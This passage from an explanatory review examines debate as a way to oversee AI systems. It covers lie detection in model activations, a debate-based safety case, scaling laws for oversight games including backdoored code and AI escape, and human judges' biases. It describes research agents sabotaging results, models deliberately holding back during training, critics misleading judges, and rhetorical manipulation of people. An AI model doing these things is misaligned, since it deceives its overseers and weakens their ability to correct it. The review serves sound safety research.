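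A lie that other players miss may still be detectable in the model's internal activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on Phi-4's activations, using examples of honest and dishonest behaviour from outside the game. Given one deceptive and one honest output from the game, the classifiers scored the deceptive one higher at least 95% of the time. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect a trivial cue, such as whether the model had been called an impostor.

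In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) let both sides learn. In their simplified New York, 150 travellers try to reach their destinations while 100 adversaries try to talk them into routes past billboards. No agent knows which side the others are on. All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B, and the researchers trained the two sides separately over ten rounds. The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% by the last round. The share who passed a billboard on the way was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%. Travellers also became more willing to follow good advice from one another, so they weren't just more suspicious of everyone.

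Throughout training, travellers refused more than 90% of individual suggestions to visit a billboard. But an agent that refuses each suggestion 90% of the time still has a 65% chance of following at least one of ten suggestions. Among travellers who at first rejected a malicious suggestion, Sinha and colleagues classified 84.6% as eventually manipulated. However, their measure counts any visit to a billboard, even by a traveller who was lost. Running the same city without adversaries would show how many of these visits were related to persuasion.

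## What the evidence means for debate as a method of oversight

In Sinha and colleagues' study, travellers got better at reaching their destinations even though adversaries still misled many of them. Debate-based oversight can similarly tolerate some wins for deceptive arguments, but honesty has to earn a model more reward than deceit over the whole of training.

### When honesty pays

Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of honest answers and 20% of dishonest ones, a truth advantage of 70 percentage points. If a random fifth of its verdicts were reversed, it would accept 74% of honest answers and 32% of dishonest ones. The advantage would shrink to 42 points and training would be slower, but it would still favor honest answers.

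A judge's mistakes are worse when the debating model can predict them. Suppose honesty succeeds 30 points more often than deceit on 90% of questions, and deceit succeeds 30 points more often on the other 10%. Honesty then has an average advantage of 24 points, but a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart succeeds most often by lying on the second kind.

Most of the experiments measure how persuasive ordinary lies are, because the experimenter picks the wrong answer that a speaker defends. When debate is used in training, the model can choose its own lie, so truthful arguments have to beat the most persuasive one it can find.

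### A safety case and its gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI company's research agent. All four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal. They consider an agent that works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

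The developers train the agent through debate and keep doing so while they use it. The argument that this is safe has four steps, all of which must hold. The table compares each step with the evidence so far.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training teaches the debaters to play almost as well as possible | Kenton and colleagues' players stopped gaining on each other | Guan and Hou's prover and estimator barely learned | A way to tell whether a model is holding back |
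| Playing well means answering correctly, with few exceptions | Proofs for some protocols; most hidden-text debates | Critics that learned to mislead judges | Evidence that real research questions have stable arguments |
| Continued training keeps errors rare during use | Accuracy levelled off near its peak in Kenton and colleagues' debates | Wells and colleagues' judge became less reliable | A test in actual use |
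| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | The datacentre is offline and regularly reset | Sabotage may take fewer bad actions as the agent improves | An estimate of how many it takes |

For the first claim, Kenton and colleagues paired generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. Both improved at first, but after about 40% of training neither was clearly gaining on the other, and they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. This suggests training had settled, though perhaps not on the best possible play.

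A model might also hold back on purpose. If it never tries an argument that would win, training can't reinforce that argument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider the lack of any guarantee against it a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it was probably not holding back.

The second claim is hard to test because the supervisors don't know the right answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible objection to its end and has a judge rule on each branch. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure is nearly always right. Prover-estimator debate was unpublished when they wrote the sketch. Its proof has since supplied part of the argument that debate closely matches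 the procedure, but only for stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank.

Even the full procedure could go wrong if a word changes its meaning between branches. One branch might call a drug "effective" because it works better than nothing, and another because it works better than existing drugs. A judge who sees each branch separately would find both sound. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this trick.

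Under the third claim, training never stops, so the judge has to withstand the pressure for as long as the agent is in use.

The fourth claim allows for some errors, but Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent can coordinate them. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, it has about 10 bad actions to coordinate. That is safe if sabotage needs 100 bad actions and unsafe if it needs five. A separately trained copy of the model also has to approve the final paper in several debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false claim, five debates would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if the judge has a blind spot that covers the claim, five debates may be no better than one.

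Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not that strong with current techniques". They also limit the argument to uses where a few errors can't cause a catastrophe, since continued training corrects an error only after the model has made it.

### Overseeing a much stronger model

None of this shows how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this for four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. For each game, they also rated models separately in the two roles and fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with general ability. They used the lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success when the other model is 400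 points stronger.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, vote out the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap grew. Elasky and colleagues cite these results as evidence of debate's lead over the other protocols, but the comparison is misleading because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half of the time, while an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other games. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time sides with the truthful debater only 3.4 percentage points more often than with the deceptive one.

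The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. With $n$ steps and a rating lead of $d$ for the overseen model at each, the chance of success is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}\right)^n.$$

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead in some game against an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Against a model 800 points more capable, the overseer trails by 400 and succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into four steps, with each overseer 200 points less capable than the model it oversees, each leads by 200 and succeeds 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time. Eight steps lower this to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseen model has the lead at equal ability,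 a single step is best.

The separate trends for judges and debaters are more encouraging for debate than the success rate. More capable judges were more accurate on three of the four question sets, and more capable debaters didn't make judges less accurate. If this continued, a human judge would be no less accurate as debaters improved. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable attackers.

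But the models span only 274 rating points, from Llama-3.2-3B to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. Each question set had just 20 questions. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to, so the flat line is weak evidence about debaters trained for weeks to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses.

A truth advantage measured at one gap in ability between debaters and judge can't be assumed to hold at a larger one. An accuracy of 76%, as with Khan and colleagues' model judges, corresponds to a rating lead of 200 points for the truth. If this lead shrank by 50 points for every 100 points the debaters gained in general ability, accuracy would fall to 64% after a gain of 200 points and to 50% after 400. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but truth's lead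 didn't clearly grow where everyone had the same material. A developer needs to know how the lead changes with the debaters' ability on the intended task, and to check this again after training the debaters.

### People as the final judges

Buhl and colleagues' judge would be a model trained to predict human verdicts, so any systematic human error could end up in the reward. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric can sway people. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. The debaters were models instructed to use only facts from the story. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side introduced the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal.

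In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulations:

- It steered the judge back to the facts it had presented first.
- It padded its argument with extra text.
- It used logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- It used technical or legal jargon that added nothing.

The researchers manipulated the true side as often as the false side. On average, judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

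The shift may be larger than typical rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. But they didn't train the debaters to persuade people, and training might produce stronger rhetoric.

People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed. The two stories where the true side went first may have been easier. If both groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was about 52%, so the true side had almost no advantage in these debates.

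### Why an even-handed trick is still harmful

A manipulation that works equally well for both sides adds 8.6 points to $p_T$ and 8.6 to $p_F$. The truth advantage doesn't change, so someone who tracked only that number would see no problem. But a debater can choose to use the manipulation and earns more reward whenever it does, so the effect doesn't average out over training as random error would.

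With 52% accuracy, the truth advantage is about 4 points. Getting an extra 10% of its answers right would raise a model's success rate by only 0.4 points, while the manipulation would raise it by 8.6 points, so training would mostly reward the manipulation. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, where the truth advantage was 68 points, the same improvement in answers would add 6.8 points. The size of the truth advantage therefore matters even when the manipulation doesn't favour falsehood, because a model can earn reward through either better answers or manipulation.

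Stacking several tricks would also reduce the advantage of true answers over false ones. A trick that raises a speaker's success rate from 50% to 58.6% multiplies its odds of success by about 1.4. Suppose a speaker succeeds 60% of the time with true answers and 40% with false ones, and then finds five independent tricks of this strength. Its success rates rise to 89% and 78%, so the advantage falls from 20 points to 11, because true answers have less room to improve.

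This calculation assumes that only one debater uses manipulative tricks. If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, and the better evidence could decide the debate again. Liu and colleagues never tested a debate in which both sides used them, so we don't know whether this happens with human judges. Even if it does, the developer would still have a model that has learned to manipulate people.

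### Can the rules protect the judge?

Supporters of debate accept that judges have weaknesses and expect good rules to compensate. Julian Michael, who led the experiments with New York University's debaters, made this case in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When asked whether debate would teach models to manipulate people, he replied that the other debater has to point out the manipulation. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments from a debater who isn't clearly acting in good faith.

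Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this defence. They rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent's rebuttal couldn't mention the manipulation. A warning might help, since participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But only 30% identified it, and they may have been more careful readers anyway.

The sceptics' best answer is that a warning is another claim the judge has to assess. A dishonest debater can accuse an honest one of manipulation, much as Wells and colleagues' critic faulted correct solutions.

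Supporters of debate can reply that the judge shouldn't have to read the whole exchange. In the protocols with the strongest theoretical support, the judge rules on one small claim at the end, which leaves much less room for padding or jargon. Liu and colleagues' judges read all six speeches and then named the culprit. Kenton and colleagues' judge also had a harder job than the theory requires, because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flaw in one step doesn't settle that, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

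However, the only attempt described here to train models on prover-estimator debate mostly failed. The training that worked used a simpler protocol and needed word limits to prevent judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues could detect the hacking because they had an answer key. On questions that need debate, a developer would see the critic winning but couldn't easily tell whether it deserved to win.

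A developer could instead work out the rules on problems with known answers and apply them elsewhere. This is probably the supporters' best remaining option. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in the same way, but note the objection that people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

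Changing the judge's task may help too. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, as some researchers have proposed for courtrooms. Participants who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nobody told them to focus on physical evidence, though, so a checklist that told judges to do so might have a smaller effect.

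The sceptics are more convincing about the protocols that researchers have used in training, since these worked only with restrictions found by trial and error, but they haven't shown that better rules are impossible. Michael himself said in 2024 that studies had shown debate making judges more accurate but not yet making models more truthful, and that this might need as much investment as training on human ratings receives. Kenton and colleagues have since taken a first step, with a small gain in mathematics.

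Michael also doubts that truthful models would solve the wider problem. A model might answer every factual question honestly and still do the wrong thing, because people often can't say exactly what they want and may be mistaken about it. Debate can help a judge decide whether an instruction was carried out, but the judge may not know what the person who gave it meant.

### Debate in current practice

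Scale, which sells training data to AI developers, already uses debate to look for mistakes in answers by human experts. In the process described in its *Building Autoraters*, two models solve each problem independently, and they debate before a third if they disagree with each other or with the expert. Scale reports that this caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. These are the company's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of debate, since two different models would probably catch more errors than one even without debating. Scale uses debate here to filter the data that models learn from and doesn't reward a model for winning.

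Developers have said less publicly about whether they use debate as a reward. In August 2026, OpenAI described work on its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards throughout training. Those categories could include critics or debate, but the description does not confirm either. Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call their results "an encouraging early step". They also warn that debate needs more training steps to reach its peak, and that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share one model. Separate models would avoid the interference but use twice as much memory.
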